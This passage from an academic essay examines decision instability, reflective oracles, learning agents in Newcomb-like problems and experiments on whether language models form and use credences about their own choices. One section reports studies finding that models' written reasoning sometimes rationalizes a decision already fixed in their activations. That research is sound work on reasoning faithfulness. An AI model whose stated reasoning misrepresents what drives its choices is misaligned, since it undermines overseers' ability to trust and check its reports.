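Death in Damascus fits this design. Suppose Death runs a copy of the man's program and writes down the city it chooses, except that one time in ten he writes down the other. If the man rides with probability q, the book lists Aleppo with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. Riding is then worth 0.9 − 0.8q and staying 0.1 + 0.8q, so E outputs 1 with probability 0.9 − 0.8q. If q were below 1/2, this probability would be above 1/2 and the man would always ride, making q equal to 1. If q were above 1/2, he would always stay, making it 0. So q must again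 be 1/2, the equilibrium in Skyrms's model. If the unpleasantness of the ride takes 0.1 off the value of going to Aleppo, q is 0.4375, also as before.

This agent makes one query, and the oracle's randomness determines the choice, so the agent has no series of credences to revise and doesn't need a stopping rule. It is assumed to be in equilibrium, like Arntzenius's ideal person, who never has to deliberate.

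The design also changes what Death can foresee. Death's copy of the program makes its own query to the oracle and gets a random answer independent of the man's, so the oracle works like a coin toss that Death can't foresee. Once the man is on the road to Aleppo, he has no reason to turn back. In the original story he does, because Death foresees which city he will go to.

If Death predicts by running a copy of the man, the man may also be unable to tell whether he is the copy. Tewolde and colleagues mention a similar case, in which developers test an AI agent in simulation and the agent must later act in the real world without knowing what it did in the test. If the man thinks he might be the copy, the states in his calculation would have to allow for the possibility that his choice determines what Death writes in the book.

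When a problem has several equilibria, the oracle's answers determine which one the agent is in. For the man who needs the doctor, one reflective oracle makes him certain to go to Aleppo, another makes him certain to stay in Damascus, and with a third he might do either. An oracle can be reflective without selecting the best of these equilibria, so the design doesn't satisfy Arntzenius's further condition.

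### The price of an oracle

The general proof that a reflective oracle exists uses a fixed point theorem and gives no method for building one. Fallenstein and colleagues give a method for a finite set of queries, provided that the programs in the set query the oracle only about one another and that each makes a limited number of queries. For n queries and at most B calls per program, the method uses a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two strategies, whose Nash equilibria give suitable answer probabilities. The program that does the opposite of its forecast needs a game with three players. Large sets produce large games, and nobody knows a fast general way to find their Nash equilibria.

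*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that some full reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce guesses that converge to the oracle's answer probabilities. But the program never indicates how close its current guess is. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) extend this result in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

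Approximating the full oracle is less useful before a deadline than Joyce's rule is in Murder Lesion. Using Joyce's rule, the agent aiming at the despot can calculate after twenty revisions that shooting is ahead by only 0.05. A program approximating the oracle might output 0.49 for a thousand rounds and later move to 0.90, and its calculations during those thousand rounds may not rule out the later change.

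Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to solve a problem about players who learn to predict each other. A player can learn her opponents' strategies from experience if she initially gives some positive probability to what they actually do, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet for all players at once, because each player's best strategy depends on her beliefs about the others, whose strategies depend on their beliefs about her. Wyeth and colleagues construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy, as well as best responses to beliefs about the class itself. If the players know the game and repeat it forever, their play comes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, they can occasionally draw one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act on it for a while. The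 probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then approaches 1. The players therefore reach approximate equilibrium through experience, but the results set no limit on how long this takes.

The construction depends on exact ties. In Matching Pennies, a player who maximizes expected utility randomizes only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to her. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that small random perturbations to the payoffs almost certainly prevent the players from learning to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their framework doesn't allow such arbitrary perturbations, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. That answers the mathematical objection, but the oracle can't do this for a machine that rounds its utilities.

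### Reasoners with limited computing power

An agent that calculates its own act is uncertain about something that follows logically from its code. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical statements and improves them over time. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

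The algorithm can price statements about its own prices. Suppose an agent faces a new version of Death in Damascus every day, and rides if and only if that day's price for "I will ride today" is below 1/2. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that prices for statements of this form converge to 1/2. Each day's price is still either below 1/2 or not, so the agent's code determines its choice. But the choice comes to depend on price differences too small for any efficient trader to exploit. The agent has a credence about its act, can access that credence, and can act on it without a random number generator.

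But it has them only in the limit and over a series of similar decisions, so it doesn't help an agent who must make a single decision by a deadline. The theorem doesn't determine the day on which the price will first be close to 1/2, and the published algorithm finds each day's prices by brute-force search, which is far too slow for practical use.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, also drop the assumption that an agent knows every logical truth. They point out that this assumption leads to contradictions when the environment can contain a description of the agent. Their agent faces a long series of decisions, which may include bets on remote digits of π or games against other agents. Each hypothesis it considers recommends an option and predicts a reward. To count as rational, the agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis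 infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards predicted.

This agent doesn't need a credence about its own act, and it doesn't calculate causal expected utilities. Suppose it repeatedly faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right nine times in ten, including when the agent is only testing a hypothesis. A hypothesis that recommends taking only the opaque box and predicts an average of $900,000 will prove accurate. One that recommends taking both boxes can accurately predict an average of only $101,000. The agent will therefore come to take only the opaque box, although causal decision theory recommends taking both. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a result about which strategies such agents can converge to when they play each other. Both this result and the criterion itself concern the long run, so neither limits how many tests an agent needs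 before it chooses well.

### Reinforcement learning

Most artificial agents that learn from rewards don't calculate expected utilities from a description of their problem. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) asked what such agents learn when the environment responds to their policy, meaning the probabilities with which they choose their acts. In their example, other drivers may start cutting off a self-driving car that is known to drive carefully every day. If the car drives carefully only on a few randomly chosen days, they won't know and will treat it as usual.

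Bell and colleagues studied value-based learners, which keep a running estimate of the reward for each act and mostly choose acts with high estimates. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the act with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries another. A softmax learner may choose any act, but is more likely to choose those with higher estimates. A number called the temperature controls how evenly it spreads the probability across acts, and the learner lowers the temperature over time.

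Their main result is that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one where every act the policy might select has the highest expected reward given that policy. The result assumes that the learner eventually takes only acts with the highest estimates, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. If some other act were better, the learner's estimates would eventually reflect this, and it would change its policy. In Death in Damascus, the even mixture of the two cities is ratifiable in this sense, although neither city is a ratifiable act.

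In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the learner's policy but not which act the learner will draw from it. If the learner takes only the opaque box with probability x, that act is worth 10x on average, and taking both boxes is worth 5 + 10x. Taking both is better by 5 whatever x is, so the only ratifiable policy is always to take both, which yields 5. Always taking only the opaque box would yield 10, but a learner that keeps trying both acts can't settle on that policy.

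A learning agent that stops experimenting might settle on taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because it may never find out that taking both is better. For such an agent, Bell and colleagues can prove only the weaker condition that all the acts it still takes must be equally good. Any policy of always doing the same thing meets that condition.

The result about ratifiable policies depends on what the predictor foresees. Bell and colleagues note that Newcomb's problem becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem if the predictor foresees the act itself with fixed accuracy and the learner can't lower that accuracy by randomizing. If he is right nine times in ten, a learner that compares average rewards will take only the opaque box. So value-based learning agrees with causal decision theory about Newcomb's problem only when the act drawn from the policy gives no evidence about the prediction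 beyond what the policy itself gives.

### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously to the learner's policy. Bell and colleagues think many realistic environments meet this condition, because even someone who has an agent's code may be able to estimate its probabilities only by running it repeatedly. But the learner may never settle on a ratifiable policy. An ε-greedy learner can't settle on one in Death in Damascus, because the only ratifiable policy there gives the two cities equal probability, and the learner always gives one city nearly all of it.

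Softmax learners do better. Bell and colleagues tested them on an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, in which the payoff is 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo, 0 for meeting him in Damascus, and 10 for escaping him in either city. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability x, the expected payoff is 10 − 5x in Aleppo and 10x in Damascus. These are equal at x = 2/3, where both are about 6.67. In simulations with 5,000 episodes per run and at least 20,000 runs for each cooling speed, the learners reliably reached this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough, but often failed to if it fell too fast. Slow cooling plays a similar role here to a large k in the Nash rule.

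Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner almost surely never settles in a three-act game they call the Repellor Problem, even with slow cooling. Each act's reward is higher when the next act in a circle is more likely, somewhat as in rock, paper, scissors. When all three acts have a probability above 1/4, each also gets a bonus that increases with its own probability. The even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, but because of the bonus, a learner close to it comes to favour whichever act is already most likely.

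They suspect that the same happens in a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors, when a win pays 1, a tie 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent uses the learner's own probabilities. In their simulations, ε-greedy learners kept switching between the three moves and stayed with each one for longer and longer. They have not proved that this continues forever. Under the continuous Darwin rule, a deliberator with these payoffs would also spiral away from equilibrium, because a tie is worth more than the average of a win and a loss.

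A learner that keeps changing its policy might still take each act in a stable proportion over the long run. Bell and colleagues show that, for learners such as ε-greedy ones, if several acts each have a positive long-run share, each must yield the same reward when the learner always takes it. In the asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, always going to Aleppo yields 5 and always staying yields 0. Because these rewards differ, an ε-greedy learner can't approach the equilibrium even as a long-run average, which would require going to Aleppo on two thirds of occasions.

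### Learning over episodes and deliberating within one

The learning in these results differs from deliberation, although both processes shift probability towards acts that seem better and can settle only where the remaining acts are tied. The learner's probabilities are its chances of performing each act, and it has no beliefs about them. It learns how much reward an act brings by performing it. The simulated learners met Death repeatedly during their 5,000 episodes, whereas the man in Damascus meets him at most once and must do all his revising beforehand.

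Deliberators and learners also evaluate acts differently. A deliberator recalculates every utility from her current credences, whereas a learner's estimates average rewards from earlier episodes, when its policy was different, and so can stay out of date for a long time. The two may therefore favour different acts for much of the time, even if they start from the same probabilities and end at the same equilibrium.

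So a learner that has settled on a ratifiable policy got there over many episodes, and in each choice it draws an act from that policy without deliberating. If the payoffs changed, it would need new episodes to adapt, whereas a deliberator could recalculate using the new payoffs. Training might produce an agent that does such calculations internally, but the theorems of Bell and colleagues don't show that it would. Experiments would be needed to find out whether trained language models do anything similar.

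### Agents that include themselves in their model of the world

A learner could instead predict its own actions as part of predicting everything else. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of such agents. In the standard theory, an agent has hypotheses about its environment and treats its own policy as separate. An "embedded Bayesian agent" has hypotheses about whole universes, including how the agent itself behaves, and updates them on both its observations and its own actions.

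Such an agent has a credence about its next act, and that credence is connected to its beliefs about the rest of the world. If another agent runs similar code or has learned a similar solution to the same task, the first agent's act is evidence about what the other will do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for simple hypotheses encourages this connection, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

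The agent then uses these credences evidentially. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so causal decision theory recommends defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The embedded agent cooperates because it expects its copy to make the same choice.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is approximately the best response given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts correlate with those of others. The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the agent must initially give some probability to the universe it is actually in. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to guarantee this for a very wide class of universes. The agents reach equilibrium only in the limit of experience,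 and the general version of the result also assumes an oracle that no one could consult in practice.

This equilibrium also differs from the one Arntzenius and Joyce have in mind. An agent who ranks acts evidentially has no instability to resolve. In Murder Lesion, for example, she refrains whatever credences she has about her own acts.

A causal decision theorist could try to use the same self-predictions differently. She could derive the credences Skyrms's model needs, in her acts and in the states given each act, from her beliefs about whole universes. But the two models treat credences about acts differently. In the model of Meulemans and colleagues, a credence about the agent's next act is a forecast based on its history, much like Siri's. In Skyrms's model, the credence changes because the agent has just calculated that one act is better. If she revises the forecast by Skyrms's rule,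 it may no longer match what her history supports. It would match only if her hypotheses correctly described how such calculations affect her behaviour. She would then be predicting the result of her own deliberation, and would face the diagonal problem again. Wyeth and colleagues use a reflective oracle to construct a self-predicting agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy, so the contradiction can be avoided in at least one idealized way.

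Evaluating whole policies instead of acts can also avoid the problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the results of Bell and colleagues as a reason to do this and describes a working program for small Newcomb-like problems. To plan, the program scores each policy by its lower expectation, the lowest average reward the policy would earn under any of a set of hypotheses.

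If an agent knows how Death responds to each policy, it can find the even mixture in Death in Damascus by comparing the policies' average rewards. It doesn't need credences about its own acts or a series of revisions, and in a small problem it can finish in finite time. But in the version of Newcomb's problem used by Bell and colleagues, the same comparison favours always taking only the opaque box, which a causal decision theorist can't accept if the predictor has already filled the boxes.

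## Whether current language models could deliberate this way

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler draws one. Many recent models write out long reasoning before they answer, so in principle a model could deliberate in writing. It could write down the probability that it will ride to Aleppo, work out the expected utility of going to each city, revise the probability and repeat.

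To deliberate this way, a language model would need a credence about its own choice, and its token probabilities don't supply one. The probability that it will write "Aleppo" next is its chance of choosing Aleppo, like the probabilities of the reinforcement learners that Bell and colleagues studied. The model has a credence about its choice only if it can estimate that chance before it chooses and use the estimate.

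### Predicting its own choices

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, finetuned a model (trained it further) on facts about how it responds to hypothetical prompts. They finetuned a second, stronger model on the same facts. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, which suggests that it had some access to information about itself that was not in the training data. When more training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed accordingly.

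In some of these tests, the model had to predict the whole distribution of its responses at a temperature of 1, where the sampler uses the token probabilities unchanged. Such a forecast is close to an act credence. But nothing in the prompts depended on what the model would do, so its forecast had no bearing on which response was best. Betley and colleagues reported a different sort of self-knowledge in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). Models they had trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training examples never named the trait. Such a description doesn't give a probability for any particular choice.

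Later comparisons have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Training improved their predictions, but each model predicted its own behaviour only as well as the other model predicted it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much an explanation of a model's behaviour helps other models to predict it. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by models from other families, even stronger models. Part of that advantage may come from the model's access to its written reasoning, though the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce written reasoning, had the advantage too.

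Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a broader test on twelve model configurations and nine evaluations of behaviour. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, with a separate rate for each school subject. The model had to predict its rates, and Blandfort and Pawar calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. They made the same comparison for predictions from other sources:

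| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself were no better than its answers about AI agents in general. Three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were not detectably better than smaller models at reporting on themselves, though a small improvement can't be ruled out.

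These rates cover many situations, whereas an act credence concerns one choice. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may represent a feature of a single response while computing it, but has no comparable representation of how often it behaves in some way across contexts. Their negative result is therefore weaker evidence against act credences than it looks. But a choice in Death in Damascus depends on reasoning the model hasn't done yet, so the model can't get the answer from its current computation either.

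Blandfort and Pawar also finetuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the records, but the training changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they used to behave. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. It resembles the man's difficulty in Damascus, but the feedback passes through training rather than through a credence that the model revises while deciding.

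Language models may be especially bad at predicting their own choices between tied options. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026) reviews earlier work by Laine and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could predict their own outputs somewhat well. But when two decision rules applied equally well, every model they tested was barely better than chance at predicting which one it would use. A deliberator in equilibrium has to make the same sort of prediction, because her options are tied.

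*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) has the design closest to Skyrms's model. In one prompt, a language model reads an ethical dilemma and gives its probabilities of taking action A and action B. In another, it forecasts the probabilities it will give after reasoning step by step. By Skyrms's condition (M), the two sets of probabilities should agree. However, the choice in these dilemmas isn't evidence about its own consequences, and two sets of probabilities can't show how a credence changes during the reasoning.

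### Interrupting the reasoning

Researchers test whether a model's leaning changes as it reasons by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer immediately. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) reviews this work, which goes back to 2023. Researchers found that year that stopping the reasoning early often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced three Qwen3 models to give an answer after every sentence of reasoning. The tasks were multiple-choice questions, numerical problems, search queries and the selection of software tools. Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32 per cent of queries, and wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its last change. Tool selections almost never changed.

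The method behind this result would miss much of what Skyrms describes, so the result is weaker evidence against deliberation than it looks. In the multiple-choice and numerical problems, Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable answer, so a model whose probability of riding fell from 0.95 to 0.55 would show no change. They also found about three brief flips per trace in these problems, in which the answer changed and then changed back within a few sentences. They treated these flips as noise and accepted a new answer only once it had lasted for several steps. This is sensible for an arithmetic problem, but in Death in Damascus it might filter out the deliberation itself.

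*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) has a similar limitation. It reports that, across five reasoning models and five benchmarks, 41 to 52 per cent of reasoning tokens come after the model first reaches its final answer. Suppose a model worked through Murder Lesion by the fast rule with a power of 8 and stopped after four revisions. Its forced answers would be shoot, refrain, shoot, refrain, shoot. The first answer matches the last, so by this measure the whole deliberation would be redundant.

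Cutting a model's reasoning short can lower its accuracy on problems with a correct answer. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), models that kept the first three quarters of their reasoning lost almost no accuracy, but with only the first quarter, they still solved slightly fewer than half of the problems they had originally got right. Some wrong answers also became right, because the later reasoning had led the model astray. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) likewise found that later interruptions gave better answers in mathematics and programming. Some models continued their reasoning inside the answer after being interrupted, so an experimenter who wants to know what a model would choose at a deadline has to check that it stopped reasoning by then.

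Longer reasoning improves a model's answers to mathematics problems because the correct answer stays the same whichever answer the model currently favours. In an unstable decision problem such as Death in Damascus, the evaluations of the options change with the option the model favours, so the gains in mathematics don't show that longer deliberation would help there.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) comes closer to measuring a changing probability. It cut reasoning off at four points, sampled eight answers at each and calculated how widely they were spread. The spread narrowed as the reasoning went on, and was small by the end whether the final answer was right or wrong. If a model reached equilibrium in the original Death in Damascus and its credences were accurate forecasts, the spread would stay wide, with each city chosen in about half the samples. But eight samples are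 too few to locate an equilibrium. If a model's chance of shooting were 0.32, for example, the observed frequency would have a standard error of about 0.17.

A fluctuating answer also does not show that a model has detected an unstable problem, because ordinary confusion can produce the same swings as the man's reasoning about Death. *Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) tracked the intermediate answers of seven open models on competition mathematics problems. The answers often settled quickly on problems the models solved confidently, and often kept changing on problems they got wrong.

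### Whether the written reasoning drives the choice

A model might write down act credences that have no influence on what it does. One way to investigate this is to look for the choice in the model's activations before it has written any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes a method that averages the activations at the last token before the reasoning starts, separately for examples that end in "yes" and examples that end in "no", and subtracts the "no" average from the "yes" average. The more closely a new example's activations align with the resulting direction, the more strongly they predict "yes".

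Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used a similar probe to predict whether a reasoning model would call a software tool, in some cases before the model had produced a single reasoning token. Altering the activations along the direction associated with the decision reversed the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often rationalized the new choice. If the same happened in Murder Lesion, the model would be writing out its calculations after it had already made its decision.

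*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports finding no early answers in a reasoning model's activations on multiple-choice questions. Boppana and colleagues (2026) had reported such answers, but they used a larger model and a stronger probe. Just before the model first mentioned an option that it would later reject, the probe identified that option 79 per cent of the time and the final answer 30 per cent of the time. So a probe that finds "Aleppo" may only have detected the word the model was about to write. The paper doesn't treat this as established for reasoning models, because one of its controls failed. With shuffled labels, the probe still scored 43 per cent, compared with about 33 per cent by chance.

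The tool-calling result also comes from choices where the model's leaning toward one option doesn't change the problem. A person would often know at once whether to use a calculator, and could explain the choice afterwards without having deliberated. Models might work differently when leaning toward an option makes that option look worse.

### Choosing with given probabilities

If a model did reach an equilibrium with act credences between 0 and 1, Arntzenius and Joyce would not require it to randomize, but its credences would be accurate only if they matched its chances of choosing each act. Models are poor at matching their choices to such credences without help. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) reports that models given alignment training, which shapes a model into a helpful assistant, were less random than the base models they were made from. They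 were also easier for a fixed opponent to beat in games that call for unpredictable play.

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested six newer models. In one task, each model had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, such as 1/3 and 2/3. Foster used nine probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, and in one condition let the models request random numbers from a tool. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the stated probabilities and how often the models chose each letter when they reasoned before choosing.

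| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 |

Foster sampled the models a limited number of times, so even perfect randomization would show a gap of about 2.5 points for the first three models and 1.3 for the others. With the tool, the models therefore did about as well as possible.

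Without it, they nearly always took the more probable letter. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 did so in all 3,840 of their choices at unequal probabilities. The equilibrium credence for shooting in Murder Lesion is 9/28, close to the 1/3 that Foster tested, so a model that behaved the same way there would refrain every time. Seeing their earlier choices didn't solve the problem. A predictor could also exploit the models' choices at equal probabilities, where five of the six mostly alternated and Gemma 4 took each letter exactly five times in every run of ten.

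Foster also had the models play a version of Matching Pennies against "another participant". Row, the player who wants the choices to match, plays each action half the time in equilibrium, even if the prize for matching on one of them rises. With reasoning but no tool, all six models chose the action with the larger prize in at least 95 per cent of replies when that prize was eight times the base amount.

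This departs from equilibrium in Foster's game, but a single deliberator's equilibrium credences should depend on her own payoffs. If Death's predictions were perfect and surviving in Aleppo were worth four times as much as surviving in Damascus, the man's equilibrium credence that he will ride to Aleppo would be 0.8. A model in Foster's game also has no reason to treat its own choice as evidence about the other player's. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a model could deliberate against a predictor.

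The models' written reasoning is more informative. In the sample Foster read, every reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. One of Gemma 4's replies noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, and continued, "But since I have to pick one". Picking one action in this way is very close to Armendt's advice, and Joyce would permit it in an unstable decision problem if the options really were tied. But the picks followed a pattern. When the two actions had equal prizes, Gemma 4, playing Row, took whichever one the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. A credence of one half would have been a bad forecast of those choices, and a Death who knew the order of the list would have predicted every one correctly.

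### Questions about predictors and copies

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues compiled a set of multiple-choice questions, now called DTBench, about Newcomb-like problems. *Every major LLM is a 1 box smoking thirder*, an informal study from early 2026, cites their finding that more capable models were more likely to take only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answers 98 per cent of the 407 capability questions correctly. Random guessing would score 40 per cent, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The questions have objectively correct answers and concern agents who face accurate predictions of their behaviour, or near-copies of themselves. In an example from *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Alice is about to face a version of Newcomb's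 problem in which both boxes are transparent, and the question is whether she should buy a sleep mask and wear it.

A model can answer that without having credences about its own acts, because Alice is the one who has to choose. The score shows that the best models can reason about such problems when somebody describes them, which is a reason to think they could set up the equations for Murder Lesion. It doesn't show that they would revise their own credences while choosing. Neither Cooper and colleagues nor Epoch AI describes any questions about decision instability, and no published question set seems to test models specifically on problems like Death in Damascus.

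Another 130 questions in DTBench test which decision theory a model favours. Only a model that ranks its acts causally has an instability to resolve by deliberating. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100 when asked for a preference. That theory evaluates an agent's decision procedure, which a predictor may have copied, and recommends taking only the opaque box. Unless told to use causal decision theory, these models may therefore have no use for deliberation to equilibrium, even if they could do it.

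Such preferences can change with training. In the same study, Kimi K2.6, an open model, was trained in situations resembling a prisoner's dilemma against a twin. After training, 24 of its answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side, and 2 moved the other way. This suggests that developers could produce a model with causal leanings, although a change in stated preferences isn't a change in how the model calculates.

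One question in the set does depend on what an agent learns from her own inclinations. Cooper describes it as analogous to the Smoking Lesion, in which a hidden condition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. According to the tickle defence, an agent who has noticed her desire learns nothing more about the condition by smoking, so even an evidential decision theorist may smoke. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the answer that corresponds to not smoking. It may have overlooked the evidence in the desire or rejected the defence, and we can't tell which from one question.

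### A test of stated act credences

No published experiment seems to have followed a model's stated act credences through an unstable problem to see whether they reach equilibrium. An experiment could do this by asking for the kind of number that *Me, Myself, and π* asks for and interrupting the reasoning where Datta and colleagues do. It would also need a Death whose predictions really depend on what the model does.

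An experimenter could arrange that by fixing the random seed, which determines the sampler's draws. She runs the model once, notes which city it chooses, and writes that city in the book nine times in ten. A second run with the same seed should end in the same choice, so the book should be right nine times in ten even though it was finished before that run began. In practice, small rounding differences can make the two runs diverge, so she would have to measure how often they agree.

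She should also avoid an equilibrium of one half, because a model that recognises the story may recite that answer. Lowering the value of going to Aleppo by 0.1 moves the equilibrium credence to 0.4375. After each reasoning step, she copies the text so far into separate branches, so that her questions don't affect the main run. In some branches she asks how likely the model is to ride, how likely the book is to list Aleppo, and what each city is worth. In others she makes the model choose, using a new random seed each time. About 600 of these forced choices per step would estimate the model's chance of riding with a standard error of 0.02.

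If the model is deliberating as Skyrms describes, its stated credence x should match the frequency of its forced choices, and its credence that the book lists Aleppo should be 0.1 + 0.8x. Over successive steps, x should rise when riding is better and fall when staying is better, until it settles near 0.4375 from any starting point. If the experimenter instead fills in the book by tossing a coin and tells the model so, the model's credence that the book lists Aleppo should stay at 0.5 whatever x is.

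She would still need to know whether the stated number has any effect, which she could test by editing it partway through the reasoning. With x at 0.30, riding is worth 0.56 and staying 0.34. If she changes x to 0.70, riding is worth 0.24 and staying 0.66, so a model that uses its credence should switch to favoring staying. If it carries on as before, the number wasn't affecting its evaluation. Following Blandfort and Pawar, she should also ask other models to forecast the choice, since accurate forecasts might reflect general knowledge of how such models behave.

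A capable model may skip the revisions and solve the equation in one line to get 0.4375. That would show that it can find the equilibrium, and the forced choices would show whether its own chance of riding had moved to that value. Foster's results suggest that its chance often wouldn't have moved there. A model that always takes the more likely option would stay in Damascus, where Death would be waiting nine times in ten.

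### The model and the program around it

A program could do most of this for the model. It could prompt the model for the value of each act in each state and the probability of each state given each act, then solve for the equilibrium, draw a random number to select an act, and carry it out. Foster's tool results suggest that the last step would work well if the program prescribes the probabilities.

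Getting consistent numbers from a model is harder. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) observes that the stakes of a decision can distort a model's beliefs. It elicits the model's belief from the evidence alone, then varies the utilities and the wording while keeping the evidence fixed. In its final system, one small specialized model reports the belief and checks whether the problem omits a cost, and another makes the decision if no cost is missing.

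In most decisions, beliefs should be kept separate from stakes, but in an unstable problem this holds only for the conditional credences. The man's credence that the book lists Aleppo, given that he goes there, shouldn't depend on how unpleasant the ride is. His overall credence that the book lists Aleppo should depend on it, because a more unpleasant ride makes him less likely to go. In equilibrium, that credence falls from 0.50 to 0.45 when the ride lowers his utility by 0.1. A program should therefore get only the conditional credences from the model and calculate the rest itself.

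In this arrangement, the program holds the act credence. Good results would show that the model can describe a decision problem correctly, but it could do this without having any credence about its own acts. The program also has to account for what Death could know about a system that randomizes, since the model's figure of 0.9 may be wrong if Death can't foresee the draw.

A model that can choose when to use tools falls between the two cases. It might write the program itself, run it and follow the result. But in Foster's game, Gemma 4 requested random numbers in 98 per cent of decisions when the prizes were equal and in 7 per cent when one prize was larger. If it used an equilibrium solver the same way, it would consult the solver when it was indifferent and act on its first evaluation when one option looked better. Joyce thinks it should keep deliberating when one option looks better at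 first.
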